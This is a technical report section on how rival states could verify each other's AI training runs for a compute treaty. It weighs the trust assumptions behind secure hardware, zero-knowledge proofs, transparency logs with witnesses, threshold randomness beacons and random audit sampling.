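In *Sealed-Glass Proofs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2017) study secure hardware whose host can see all the program's data and random choices but can't change the computation or see the signing key. This hardware can still support zero-knowledge proofs if the host is also the prover, because the prover already knows the secrets and the remote verifier receives only the signed output.

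The network card fits this model well. It sits in the prover's server and hashes the prover's traffic, so a leak to the prover would not let a false hash through. A leak would matter if the card held a secret the verifier wanted to keep from the prover, such as the audit seed before the record is frozen. With a public beacon, the card never has to hold such a secret.

The transparent-enclave model protects the card only if the key that signs its hashes stays hidden. Many protected programs create their own signing key and use the chip's attestation to show that the key belongs to them. This key is ordinary program data, so a transparent enclave would reveal it to the prover, who could then sign anything. Chuang and colleagues extracted software keys of this kind on AMD machines. The card would therefore need a signing key that stays hidden even when the program's memory is exposed. Tramèr,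 Zhang and colleagues consider a version of their model with small, leak-resistant modules for such tasks.

If the chip's own signing key leaks, no guarantee is left. An attacker can sign any output for any program without running it, so integrity is lost. Secrecy is also lost, because nobody can tell a real enclave from a fake one before sending it data. In the model, one stolen key defeats every processor from that maker. On real machines, the damage can be limited to one chip if the verifier knows which chip to reject.

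*DDRop* defeats the model by changing what the processor signs, while the signing key stays secret. A verifier that relies on a leaky enclave must therefore assume that the host can observe the enclave but not tamper with it, which is hard to justify when the host can open the server.

### The dispute over shared chips

Baker and colleagues think that security features inside AI chips could give a verifier the clearest view of how the chips are used, and eventually the smallest margin of error. Some of these features are already common because they help with ordinary cybersecurity. But the verifier might not trust the supplier, and states might have to replace insecure chips. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around chip-based verification until research makes substantial progress. They call for open, thoroughly vetted designs, for makers of leading AI chips to adopt them,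 and for a reliable way to check that a scanned chip matches its published design.

Cankaya recommends that researchers give very low priority to building processors that two rival states can both trust. One reason is that new AI hardware takes years to reach data centres. Another is that it is hard to prove a chip contains nothing harmful. Researchers have built a hardware trojan, a hidden malicious change to a chip, by altering only the impurities that control how its transistors behave. The change added no components and left the layout the same, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal it. Cankaya also points to nuclear arms control, where three decades of work on mutually trusted electronics have produced only extremely simple chips.

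Experts disagree mainly over whether inspection could ever establish what a chip does. Comparing a scan with the published layout would not catch a trojan that leaves the layout unchanged, so the check that Baker and colleagues want would have to examine more than the layout. Engineers designing a chip for a treaty would plan for physical attacks, which Intel and AMD had excluded from the start, so the attacks of 2025 and 2026 don't show that a shared chip is impossible.

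For an agreement in the next few years, Cankaya has the stronger case. Nobody has built the vetted chip that Baker and colleagues describe, and researchers have repeatedly broken the commercial alternatives. Even Baker and colleagues treat on-chip features as only one of six layers.

Cankaya proposes that each state rely on processors it made itself and compare the results, with only simple optical parts that both sides can inspect. Each state must still trust its own chips, and Cankaya acknowledges that securing the supply of the more complex ones, such as the signal processors that turn light into bits, takes years and expensive infrastructure.

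## What must be true for a succinct proof to be believed?

The network card records what passed between machines, but a succinct proof is needed to show that the training arithmetic was correct. The prover can generate the proof on any computer, because tampering with the proving software should only produce proofs that fail verification. The verifier must therefore trust the mathematics, the setup, and the code that defines and checks the proof.

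Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list three things the verifier must trust in their design: one public program, the specifications of some special-purpose circuits, and the soundness of the zkVM's proof system. Each involves several assumptions.

### From a program to a proof

The design uses RISC Zero, a commercial zkVM, as its reference. RISC Zero produces hash-based proofs, often called STARKs. In simplified form, the process has six steps:

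1. A compiler translates the public program into instructions for a simple processor. The verifier assumes that the instructions do what the source code says.
2. The zkVM runs the instructions and records every intermediate value in a large table. A set of equations, called the circuit, defines which tables are valid. The verifier assumes that no table from a wrong computation satisfies the equations.
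3. The software adds redundancy to the table and commits to the result with a Merkle tree. The verifier assumes that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash.
4. The proof needs random challenges that the prover can't choose. Since no verifier is present to send them, the prover hashes everything it has committed to so far and uses the output. The verifier assumes that the hash function behaves like a random function.
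5. The proof opens the table at a limited number of random positions. The verifier assumes that this number is large enough, which depends on results from coding theory.
6. The verifier's software checks the proof. The verifier assumes that the software makes every necessary check.

The fourth step can fail even with a good hash function. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024), a survey of flaws in proof systems, traces the "Frozen Heart" vulnerability to incomplete descriptions in the original papers.

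The same step also changes what a small error probability means, because a prover that generates its own challenges can discard failed attempts and retry in private. At 80 bits of security, a cheater needs roughly 2^80 attempts. That would be expensive but conceivable for a state with large data centres, whereas 2^128 attempts would not be feasible.

### Hash-based proofs, Groth16 and wrapping

Groth16, which the running example uses for its outer proof, works differently. Each proof consists of three points on elliptic curves, which the verifier checks with one equation. The main assumption is that nobody can work backwards from published points to the secret numbers that produced them. The security argument also needs an assumption similar to knowledge of exponent, the assumption that Naor found hard to refute.

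| | Hash-based proof | Groth16 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 200 kilobytes in the running example | 128 bytes |
| Time to check | Grows slowly with the computation | Constant |
| Main hard problem | Breaking the hash function | Recovering secret numbers from curve points |
| Other mathematics | Coding-theory bounds | Knowledge assumptions |
| Trusted setup | None | One for each circuit |
| Effect of a large quantum computer | No known break | Forgery becomes possible |

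Developers often combine the two because a hash-based proof is relatively fast to generate and a Groth16 wrapper shrinks it. In the running example, the final proof is about 1,500 times smaller.

The smaller proof needs both sets of assumptions. If the prover can forge the inner proof, it can wrap the forgery without breaking Groth16, because it really does have an inner proof that passes. If it can forge the outer proof, it doesn't need an inner one. In the notation of the fault formula:

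hash-based proof = L + C + H + B + V

wrapped proof = L + C + H + B + W + E + T + V

- L: the compiler produces the wrong instructions.
- C: the circuit lacks a necessary equation.
- H: the hash function fails.
- B: the coding-theory bound is false for the chosen settings.
- V: the verifier's software accepts a bad proof.
- W: the wrapper's own circuit omits one of the inner proof's checks.
- E: someone solves the elliptic-curve problem.
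- T: the trusted setup fails.

Wrapping therefore adds three single points of failure. Blockchain projects accept them because checking a large proof on a blockchain is expensive. L2BEAT, a group that assesses the risks of systems built on the Ethereum blockchain, reports in *The trusted setups framework for ZK Catalog* that almost every proof system in use on Ethereum relies on a trusted setup. This includes most of the hash-based systems, because they add a wrapper at the end.

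A state checking another state's training run has no such constraint, since a 200-kilobyte proof is only the size of a small photograph. It could check the inner proof directly, which would remove W, E and T from the formula. The prover would first have to confirm that the inner proof keeps its data secret, because some applications use these proof systems without the zero-knowledge property. Chaliasos and colleagues note that developers can usually add this property with little overhead.

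### The trusted setup

If the wrapper stays, the two states need a setup that both can accept. During the setup, participants take turns mixing their own secret random numbers into the public parameters. An attacker would need every participant's secret to forge proofs, so one honest participant is enough to prevent this.

This rule suits rival states well because a verifier that takes part and destroys its own secret doesn't have to trust any other participant for soundness. However, Groth16 needs a new setup for every circuit and every new version of a circuit, so a software update that changes the wrapper would require the participants to run another setup.

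Most users of a blockchain did not take part in the setup, so they need evidence about who did. L2BEAT grades setups red, yellow or green. For a yellow grade, a setup must meet five conditions:

- the organisers published every contribution, and anyone can verify the final output;
- the software that participants ran is open source;
- at least 30 contributions were made;
- the organisers announced the setup publicly and let anyone join;
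- participants have public identifiers, such as an email address or a GitHub account.

Without the identifiers, the organisers could have made all the contributions themselves. A green grade also requires at least 150 contributions, and any setup that misses a yellow condition is red. L2BEAT admits that the two cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary. It initially graded RISC Zero's Groth16 setup green and Polygon zkEVM's, which had 55 contributions, yellow. It graded the setup for SP1, another zkVM, red because SP1's developers had run it privately with too few participants. When one proof wraps another, the lowest grade applies to the whole system.

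The grades mostly address the risk that participants collude. But the first two known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits, in February 2026, happened because two blockchain projects had skipped the last step of the setup (zkSecurity, *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*).

To see why this mattered, consider the equation that a Groth16 verifier checks:

e(A, B) = e(α, β) · e(x, γ) · e(C, δ)

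The prover supplies the points A, B and C. The setup supplies α, β, γ and δ, and the verifier computes x from the public claim. The function e, called a pairing, combines two points into one value and satisfies e(P, Q) · e(R, Q) = e(P + R, Q).

The skipped step should have replaced δ with a random point. Without it, γ and δ kept the same placeholder value, so the last two terms combine into e(x + C, γ). An attacker can choose C = −x to make this term equal 1, then set A = α and B = β to make the two sides equal. All of these values are public, so the attacker can forge a proof of any claim without solving a hard mathematical problem.

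An attacker emptied one project, Veil, of about $5,000. Friendly hackers removed roughly $1.5 million from the other, Foom, before a thief could. In the fault formula, the setup needs two terms:

T = S + t₁·t₂· … ·tₙ

Here tᵢ means that participant i keeps or leaks its secret, and S means that someone ran the setup incorrectly. Adding honest participants shrinks the product but does not make S less likely. Anyone can detect this particular mistake by checking whether γ and δ are equal.

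### The proximity-gap conjectures

The unwrapped proof avoids the setup but still depends on B, the coding-theory bound. In late 2025, mathematicians disproved part of what designers had assumed about that bound.

A Reed–Solomon code adds redundancy to data by treating the data as a polynomial and evaluating it at extra points. The rate ρ is the length of the data divided by the length of its encoding, so at ρ = 1/2 the encoding is twice as long as the data. Any two different valid encodings disagree in at least about 1 − ρ of their positions, so even one false entry in the table changes at least about that share of the encoding.

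A cheating prover could commit to something that isn't a valid encoding. The proof system therefore tests whether each committed column is close to a valid one. To save work, it combines two columns f and g into f + z·g, where z is a random number, and tests only the combination. This is safe if a bad column almost always produces a bad combination. A few exceptional values of z may hide the problem. If the number of exceptional values is a, out of q possible values, the probability of drawing one is a/q.

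Suppose the combination differs from every valid encoding in at least a fraction d of its positions. As in the audit calculation, s random checks miss all the differences with probability (1 − d)^s. With a larger d, fewer checks are enough, so the proof is smaller.

Mathematicians had proved that the method works for d up to about 1 − √ρ, a limit known as the Johnson radius. Many designers assumed that it works almost up to 1 − ρ. For ρ = 1/2, the difference is large:

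| | Largest d | Chance that one check misses | Checks needed for 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 29% | 71% | 200 |
| Conjectured | 50% | 50% | 100 |

In *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*, Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues (2025) state the conjecture precisely. For any d below 1 − ρ by a fixed margin, the number of exceptional values should be at most proportional to n^τ, where n is the length of the encoding and τ is a constant. They refute this by showing that, for every constant τ, some codes and distances have more exceptional values than this limit.

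Two other papers appeared within days. *On the Distribution of the Distances of Random Words* (Diamond and Gruen, 2025) disproved an earlier version of the conjecture using codes whose rate shrinks towards zero. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved three related conjectures behind FRI and several of its successors, and proposed weaker conjectures to replace them. FRI is the test that RISC Zero and many other zkVMs use.

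None of this affected the proved region. Ben-Sasson and colleagues improved the results there by reducing the bound on a, the number of exceptional values, from the order of n² to the order of n. If n is 2^20 and q is 2^124, and constant factors are ignored, a/q falls from 2^-84 to 2^-104. Three of the researchers work for StarkWare, a company that builds hash-based proof systems.

### How much security was lost?

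How much security is lost depends on a system's settings and on what one is still willing to assume. zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* estimates that moving to the nearest settings not yet refuted makes proofs 2 to 3 percent larger. Proof size depends mainly on the number of checks, so a system that kept its current settings would lose about two or three bits out of 100 under the new conjectures. Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, gives a more pessimistic illustration, in which an advertised 100 bits might really be 80. If one assumes only what mathematicians have proved, the 100 checks in the table above provide 50 bits.

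These losses weakened deployed systems without breaking them. The new papers removed the justification for some settings, but a forger would still need a practical way to exploit the gap. Ben-Sasson and colleagues describe attacks only on simple test problems. A system can return to settings that have been proved secure simply by making more checks, which roughly doubles proof size and checking time but hardly affects the prover's work.

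A treaty verifier could require proofs whose security doesn't depend on any conjecture about proximity gaps. This would increase a proof from 200 to 400 kilobytes, which is negligible compared with the resources a training run uses.

For Ethereum the choice is harder, because thousands of computers must receive each proof quickly. The Ethereum Foundation, which funds the blockchain's development, created a calculator called soundcalc that estimates a zkVM's security from its settings and the latest mathematical results. Kadianakis then announced targets for zkVM teams:

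| Deadline | Provable security | Largest final proof | Other requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of February 2026 | None set | None set | Connect all circuits to soundcalc |
| End of May 2026 | 100 bits | 600 KiB | Outline how the proofs fit together |
| End of 2026 | 128 bits | 300 KiB | Formal argument that the combination is sound |

The last column matters because a modern zkVM splits a long computation into pieces and uses further proofs to join them. Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (2026) warn in *zkEVM Security Sprint* that the parts may each be sound while the assumptions connecting them remain unstated. They asked teams for a full description in three instalments and moved the final deadline to early December 2026.

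The calculator is software and could contain mistakes. In the summer of 2026, interns at Symbolic Software (2026) worked on a version in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In August, the Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) introduced better.codes, a public contest in which people direct AI agents to work on one Reed–Solomon problem. Lean checks each submission, and every accepted proof raises the proven security level towards 128 bits.

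Progress beyond the Johnson radius may be difficult. Ben-Sasson and colleagues showed, as did Crites and Stewart, that sufficiently strong results there would also advance list decoding, a much older open problem about how many valid encodings can lie near a damaged one. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) sets out the remaining questions for a prize that the Foundation is funding.

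As of December 2026, Axiom, which develops the zkVM OpenVM, has made the clearest public commitment of any team. Version 1.5.0 offers 100 bits of provable security, and Axiom promises to maintain that level in version 2.0. That level meets the May security target but not the December one. The Ethereum Foundation's *Track Progress* table, updated on 2 November, shows OpenVM and two other zkVMs passing all 72 tests of whether they execute instructions correctly, but these tests do not measure bits of security. In August, the Foundation still said that the full 128-bit guarantee of deployed systems depended on conjectures.

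### Bugs in circuits and software

Mistakes in code have been far more common than failures of mathematics. Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 vulnerabilities reported between 2018 and 2024 and sorted them by where they occurred:

| Layer | Vulnerabilities | Of these, could let a false claim pass |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | 99 | 94 |
| Proof-system code, including the checking program | 23 | 17 |
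| Software connecting the proof to an application | 13 | 11 |
| Compilers | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 141 | 124 |

Only three of the 141 bugs broke the zero-knowledge property, so the bugs put verifiers at much greater risk than provers. In almost all the circuit bugs, the developers had left out a necessary equation. Many of the reports did not include a working attack, so some of the bugs may not have been exploitable.

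The counts also depend on where people looked. Professional audits found 86 of the 99 circuit bugs but none of the compiler bugs, all of which came from public bug trackers. Researchers found more compiler bugs when they tested compilers directly. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 13 bugs, seven of which affected soundness, in four toolchains for writing circuits.

A zkVM avoids the need to write a new circuit for every program, but its own circuit must describe every processor instruction correctly. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*, explain one failure in OpenVM. An instruction to add −1 stores that value as 4,095, and the circuit rebuilt it from two smaller pieces:

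255 + 15 × 256 = 4,095

The second piece should always be below 16, but the circuit didn't enforce this. A dishonest prover could supply 31 instead of 15, and the circuit would use 8,191. The program would run normally for honest users, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal such bugs.

Wen and colleagues built a tool that deliberately alters recorded values where bugs are likely and checks whether the zkVM still accepts the proof. They found 14 new bugs in four of six leading zkVMs, and the developers fixed them all. Three of the zkVMs had independently failed to protect a register that must always contain zero. When tested on known bugs, the tool found 25 of 37, but only one of the five in RISC Zero. *Arguzz* (2025) describes an earlier tool that found a missing equation in RISC Zero's circuit, for which the company paid a $50,000 reward.

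The running example would need more circuits than an ordinary zkVM. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add eight special-purpose ones, called precompiles, mostly for the arithmetic that AI chips use. One of these, which multiplies and adds numbers, accounts for more than 99 percent of the equations in a proof. It would have to reproduce the chip's rounding exactly, and tests of standard processor instructions would not cover it. If it lacked a needed equation, the verifier could accept false arithmetic in every audited step.

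Even a perfect circuit proves only that the compiled program ran. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) examines how an attacker could submit a harmless-looking change to the source code that triggers a known compiler bug. It starts from a list of 124 such bugs in LLVM, the compiler framework that the studied zkVMs use, all fixed between July 2024 and September 2026. Two states could therefore agree on every line of the public source code and still check proofs about a different program, so they would need to inspect the compiled version too.

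The checking program has failed as well. OtterSec's *Unverified evaluations in Dusk’s PLONK* (2026) describes software that accepted four values from the prover without comparing them with the trusted commitments. A prover could therefore forge a proof of any false statement. Sun's *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet’s zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor* (July 2026) reports that Axiom's AI system found a soundness bug in the proof system protecting about $400 million of assets and confirmed it by forging a proof.

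Formal verification can reduce these risks by having a computer check a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. But zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* points out that the specification may omit an important property, or the deployed code may differ from the verified code.

In 2024, Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed malicious attack on these systems. The theft from Veil came in February 2026. In June, attackers twice drained Aztec Connect, a retired blockchain system, taking about $2.2 million each time. One theft exploited a missing equation in a circuit, and the other a flaw in the surrounding software. None of these attacks relied on the disproved conjectures.

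This is expected, given how much work each attack takes. If a proof's security drops from 100 bits to 80, a cheater still needs about 2^80 attempts, whereas a missing equation may let them forge a proof on the first try. Mathematicians also published their refutations of the conjectures, while a state that found a circuit bug could keep it secret.

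## What must be true of the public log and the random challenges?

A sound proof about one training step gives little assurance if the prover could rewrite the record afterwards or knew beforehand which steps the verifier would choose. In the running example, the log must prevent changes to the record, and the beacon must make the verifier's choice unpredictable.

### What a Merkle tree proves

Most public logs store their entries in a Merkle tree. Each time the log grows, its operator signs the new root. Anyone can then ask for two kinds of proof.

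An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. It consists of the neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the signed root from that entry.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier root. Suppose that a log has four entries, and let a, b, c and d stand for their hashes. The root is:

r₄ = H( H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d) )

After two more entries, e and f, the root becomes:

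r₆ = H( r₄ ‖ H(e ‖ f) )

A reader who kept r₄ needs only one more hash, H(e ‖ f), to recompute r₆. If the operator had changed c in the meantime, the result would not match the operator's r₆. The operator could hide the change only by finding two inputs with the same hash.

Neither proof shows that an entry is true. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) describes a format for signed records of AI decisions and notes that anyone with a valid signing key can sign a false report. The proofs don't show that the log is complete either, because a consistency check can detect a deleted entry but not one that nobody submitted.

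A dishonest operator can also show different logs to different readers, which engineers call a split view. The operator keeps two trees and signs both, and each tree passes every consistency check. In the running example, a prover colluding with the operator could prepare two frozen records and present whichever one does better in the audit.

### Certificate Transparency

The best-known system of public logs, Certificate Transparency, protects web browsing. A browser recognises a bank's website by its certificate, which is signed by an organisation called a certificate authority. A careless or dishonest authority could give an impostor a certificate for the bank. Public logs let the bank find the false certificate, though they don't stop the authority from issuing it. As the cryptography engineer Valsorda explains, a user can rely on a logged entry immediately as long as someone able to judge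 it will eventually check it.

A public log works for certificates because a bank knows which ones it requested. Nobody can judge a training run's log this way, because its entries are hashes, and a hash of invented numbers looks just like a hash of real ones. A reader might notice a missing or late entry, but only the audit can test whether the hashed numbers are real.

Browser makers decide which logs to accept. According to *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (Wilson, 2025), Mozilla accepts logs from a list that Google's Chromium project maintains. Mozilla requires operators to stay online and add entries promptly, and it can disqualify any log. Two rival states would have to agree on who can accept and disqualify logs.

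A Certificate Transparency log can return a signed promise to include a certificate and add it to the tree later. An audit needs prompt inclusion because the operator could break such a promise after seeing which steps the beacon selected. The record should count as frozen only once a signed root covers it.

### Witnesses and the quorum rule

To detect a split view, someone has to compare the roots that different readers receive. Newer systems give this job to witnesses, independent organisations that check each new root before readers rely on it. The specification *tlog cosignature* defines a cosignature as a witness's statement that it has verified the log's consistency.

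Sigsum is a current logging system that uses witnesses. Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum* explains that each verifier follows a policy, which lists the public keys of acceptable logs and witnesses and sets a quorum, the number of witnesses that must cosign a proof. For example, a policy could require cosignatures from three of five listed witnesses. transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* recommends such a quorum to guarantee that all readers see the same log, but notes that witnesses don't examine the contents of entries.

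With a quorum of three out of five, an operator needs only one dishonest witness to get two conflicting trees cosigned. The trees need three cosignatures each, or six in total, and an honest witness signs only one of them because the other would fail its consistency check. A dishonest witness can sign both. The operator then shows one tree to two of the honest witnesses and the other tree to the remaining two, so both trees reach the quorum.

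In general, if the policy requires k cosignatures from n witnesses, a split view needs at least 2k − n dishonest ones. The table assumes, as before, that each of five witnesses has an independent 10 percent chance of being dishonest:

| Cosignatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Chance of having that many | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 41% | 2 |
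| 4 of 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0.001% | 0 |

The attack also needs a dishonest operator who can keep the honest witnesses from comparing roots. Even so, requiring four of the five witnesses is much better for a treaty than requiring three, although it means only one can be offline.

Witnesses must also have followed the log for long enough to detect a rewrite. *Meaning of a single cosignature?*, a message on Sigsum's mailing list, raises the question of what a witness's first cosignature means when the witness has no earlier root to compare with the current one. A witness that joined on the last day of a training run could honestly sign a tree that the operator had rewritten the day before. Both states should therefore have all the witnesses in place before training starts.

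A thief who steals the log's signing key can do what a dishonest operator can do, but still needs the witnesses. With witnesses included, the formula for the log is:

log = H + (O + K)·W

- H: someone breaks the hash function.
- O: the operator rewrites entries or signs conflicting trees.
- K: someone steals the log's signing key.
- W: too few honest witnesses compare the roots.

### Keeping the data available

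The root of a hash tree commits the prover to the data under it but doesn't store that data. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the verifier's signature on the final record doesn't show that the prover still has the numbers that were hashed.

For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the weights at each step occupy about 810 gigabytes. Storing 100 steps takes 81 terabytes, which is modest for a large data centre, but storing a million steps would take 810,000 terabytes. The prover could instead save occasional checkpoints and rerun the training from them, but it would have to record everything needed to reproduce the same bits, including the state of the random number generators.

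Another proposed version audits the run in short windows. The prover freezes the record of each window, the verifier draws the challenges, and the prover answers them before deleting the data. Late answers and missing data both count as failures. With windows of 100 steps, a million-step run would need 10,000 freezes, so the log and the beacon would have to work reliably throughout training.

### How a threshold beacon works

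drand is a public beacon whose members produce each random value together. Its quicknet network publishes a value every three seconds, according to drand (2023). The process has four steps:

1. During setup, the members jointly generate a public key and a secret key. Each member receives a share of the secret key, and nobody holds the whole key.
2. In each round, every member uses its share to sign the round number.
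3. Once a minimum number of these partial signatures is available, anyone can combine them into a complete signature. This minimum is the threshold.
4. The hash of the complete signature is the random value. Anyone can check the signature with the network's public key.

Only one valid signature exists for each drand round, so the members can't choose between several possible values. But if a threshold of members pool their shares, they can calculate every future value. drand's *Security Model* therefore treats corruption of that many members as something that must never happen, even though the attacker still could not change any value.

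drand's *Join us as a partner!* gives the current membership as 15 independent organisations, which call themselves the League of Entropy. The threshold must be more than half of the nodes, the computers that take part. If each organisation ran one node, at least eight would have to collude to predict a value.

The number of organisations needed could be smaller, because one organisation can run several nodes. The League of Entropy's *DRAND network status* page lists three under the company Protocol Labs. The threshold can also change. Randamu's *fastnet to be sunset long live quicknet* reports that the League cut an older network from 21 nodes with a threshold of 11 to 14 nodes with a threshold of 8. A verifier can read the threshold in the network's configuration but must also find out who controls the nodes, since one government might be able to give orders to several operators.

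drand regularly gives its members new shares, so an attacker who has stolen only a few must start again. The secret key behind the shares stays the same, however. Former members who kept enough shares from the same period could still combine them and predict new values. The verifier must therefore trust past groups as well as the present one.

It must also assume that nobody can forge the beacon's signature without the shares. The signature determines the random value, so anyone who could forge a future round's signature could predict that round's value. drand's signatures rely on elliptic-curve mathematics, as Groth16 does.

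### Outages and weaker beacons

The threshold affects reliability as well as secrecy. In a network of 15 nodes with a threshold of 8, the beacon stops if eight nodes go offline. Raising the threshold to 12 would make the beacon's output harder to predict, but it would then stop if only four nodes went offline.

The League's status page showed no downtime in the 90 days to 28 February 2026. Continued operation also depends on funding, some of which comes from users. Filecoin, a data storage network that relies on drand, awarded $31,000 for public relays and quarterly renewal of the shares.

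An outage can let a false claim through only if the states respond to it badly, for example by letting the prover choose a replacement for the missing round, which gives the prover a second draw. The states need to agree on the replacement rule before training starts.

An attacker could also delay a value without stopping the network permanently. drand describes an attack in which someone who controls one node disables enough of the others that this node holds the last missing share. The attacker then learns the value first and decides when to release it. If the record stayed open until the beacon published its value, a prover could use the delay to change the record. The deadline for closing the record should therefore depend on the round's scheduled time, even if the value appears late.

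Other public sources of randomness have weaknesses that are harmless in their usual setting but would matter in an audit. The anonymity network Tor generates a shared random value that an attacker can predict about 12 hours early, according to the Tor Project's *Security Analysis*. An audit that used this value would have to freeze the record at least 12 hours before the value is published.

On the Ethereum blockchain, the computer whose turn it is to add a block also contributes to the randomness. Its operator can work out the result beforehand and skip the turn if the result is unfavorable. *Native Randomness Sourcing with Looser Guarantees* (2026) estimates that skipping a turn cost a median of about 0.056 ether in July 2026, which is almost nothing for a state.

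Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifiable Random Sampling* that an ordinary beacon can't guarantee fresh values if its whole committee is corrupt. They propose using a quantum computer to produce randomness that outsiders can check. The check depends on a strict time limit, because a classical computer could imitate the quantum one if it had enough time. Their design therefore still needs a trustworthy public record of when each message appeared.

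### Freezing the record before the draw

Even with a good log and a good beacon, the record must be fixed before the prover learns the random value. Otherwise, the prover can move all its cheating to places the audit won't examine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the order of these steps "load-bearing".

In their base design, no clock is necessary, because the verifier keeps its seed secret until it has signed the final record.

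A public beacon publishes its values whether or not the record is ready. A signature on the record shows who signed it but not when. The prover can show that it finished the record after a certain round by including that round's value, which nobody knew earlier. To show that it finished before a later round, it needs an outside party that received the record before that round and can vouch for the time.

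*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes such a system, built on drand's quicknet. The data holder commits to its data, names the current beacon round, a, and sends the commitment to several independent servers. Round a + 2 will select the sample. Each server accepts the commitment only if its clock shows more than one second left before round a + 2, and then signs a timestamped receipt. It must reject a late commitment rather than move it to another round.

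If an honest server's clock is wrong by at most one second, then:

actual time ≤ recorded time + 1 second < scheduled time of round a + 2

A server's signed receipt with a time before the random draw indicates that the commitment existed before the random value. But a dishonest server could accept a commitment after the draw and sign an earlier time, and nobody could detect this from its receipt alone. The verifier therefore requires receipts from several servers, which makes the order reliable if at least one of them is honest and has an accurate clock.

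Naming the round beforehand also helps prevent servers from selecting different samples for the same commitment. In a test, three servers each used the next round according to their own clocks. When the commitment reached the first and last servers 1.5 seconds apart, they chose different rounds in 30 of 60 trials, and different rounds almost always selected different samples. When the round was named beforehand, no two servers that accepted the same commitment disagreed.

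The states in a treaty audit could leave an hour between the freeze and the draw, so that a clock would have to be wrong by about an hour to cause trouble. The log's witnesses could supply the timestamps, because Sigsum cosignatures already include the time of signing. With a three-out-of-five rule, backdating a record would take three dishonest witnesses, although a split view would take only one.

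The formulas for the draw and the complete audit are:

draw = P + S + T

audit = log + draw = H + (O + K)·W + P + S + T

- P: enough past or present beacon members pool their shares.
- S: someone forges the beacon's signature without the shares.
- T: every required timestamp falsely shows that the freeze came before the draw.

If the witnesses supply the timestamps, W and T are no longer separate risks, because the same dishonest witnesses could cause both.

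### What a random audit can find

The earlier calculations of missed deviations all follow one formula. If a share α of the items is bad, the chance that k random checks miss every bad item is:

(1 − α)^k ≈ e^(−αk)

The Paris design makes 4,605 checks so that, if 1 percent of the entries are bad, the chance of missing all of them is about 10^-20. That chance requires αk to be about 46.05, where α is the share of bad entries and k is the number of checks. A set of entries a thousand times larger would need the same number of checks, because only the share of bad entries matters.

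Sampling whole steps is more expensive, so the audit can afford fewer checks. The table shows the results for a run of one million steps, assuming that the verifier recognises a bad step whenever it checks one:

| Steps with cheating | Share of the run | Chance that 1,000 checks find one | Checks needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 99.996% | About 460 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | About 4,600 |
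| 100 | 0.01% | 10% | About 45,000 |
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 990,000 |

Proving one full step costs an estimated $14,000, so 1,000 checks would cost $14 million and 4,600 would cost about $64 million. A verifier could hardly demand 4,600 checks on a $100 million training run unless it checked only small parts of each step.

A prover that wants to exceed a compute limit by a large amount has to cheat often. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider a prover that secretly trains on ten times as much data as it declared. Nine in ten pieces of its training data would be missing from the committed dataset, so two random checks would find the cheating 99 percent of the time. If the prover added only 10 percent more data, about one piece in eleven would be missing, and it would take 49 checks to have the same chance of finding the cheating.

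All these rates fall to zero if the prover knows in advance which steps will be drawn, because it can then limit its cheating to the other 999,000 steps.

### Repeated draws

A prover that can't predict the random draw may still try to repeat it. Karamuk and colleagues describe how a data holder could register several commitments to the same data, each with a different order or different random values. Because the selection depends on both the commitment and the beacon, each version gets its own sample. The data holder could then publish only the version whose sample contains nothing bad. For a training run, the prover could prepare several versions of the final record without retraining the model.

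If one audit catches the prover with probability P, the chance that at least one of g independent draws lets it escape is 1 − P^g. For cheating in 0.1 percent of steps, P is 63 percent with 1,000 checks:

| Draws available | Chance of escaping |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 10 | 99% |

The second row also shows how a split view can help the prover, since a second frozen record can give it a second draw of the random challenges. Skipping a turn on Ethereum could also give it a second draw.

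To stop the prover from quietly abandoning an unfavourable result, Karamuk and colleagues let the two sides agree on a name for the record in advance. Each server registers only one commitment under that name, and after the draw the verifier asks all the required servers what they registered. If the prover doesn't supply complete evidence for the registered version, it fails the audit, even if it blames a technical fault. An honest prover can therefore fail because its equipment broke.

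Yeoh and colleagues use a simpler rule for their random samples, in which the verifier must take the first valid result after a time it has specified. With either rule, the states still need to stop the prover from starting again under a new name. They could require the prover to declare every run before training begins and account for every run it abandons.

Repeated draws also weaken deterrence. In a simple model from Karamuk and colleagues, a prover gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if the verifier catches it. Cheating brings no net gain on average if L is at least G × (1 − p)/p, where p is the overall chance of detection. With one draw and a 63 percent chance of detection, a penalty of about 0.6 times the gain is enough. With five draws, detection falls to 10 percent, and the penalty must be about nine times the gain.

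## What does the stack assume about the site and the rule?

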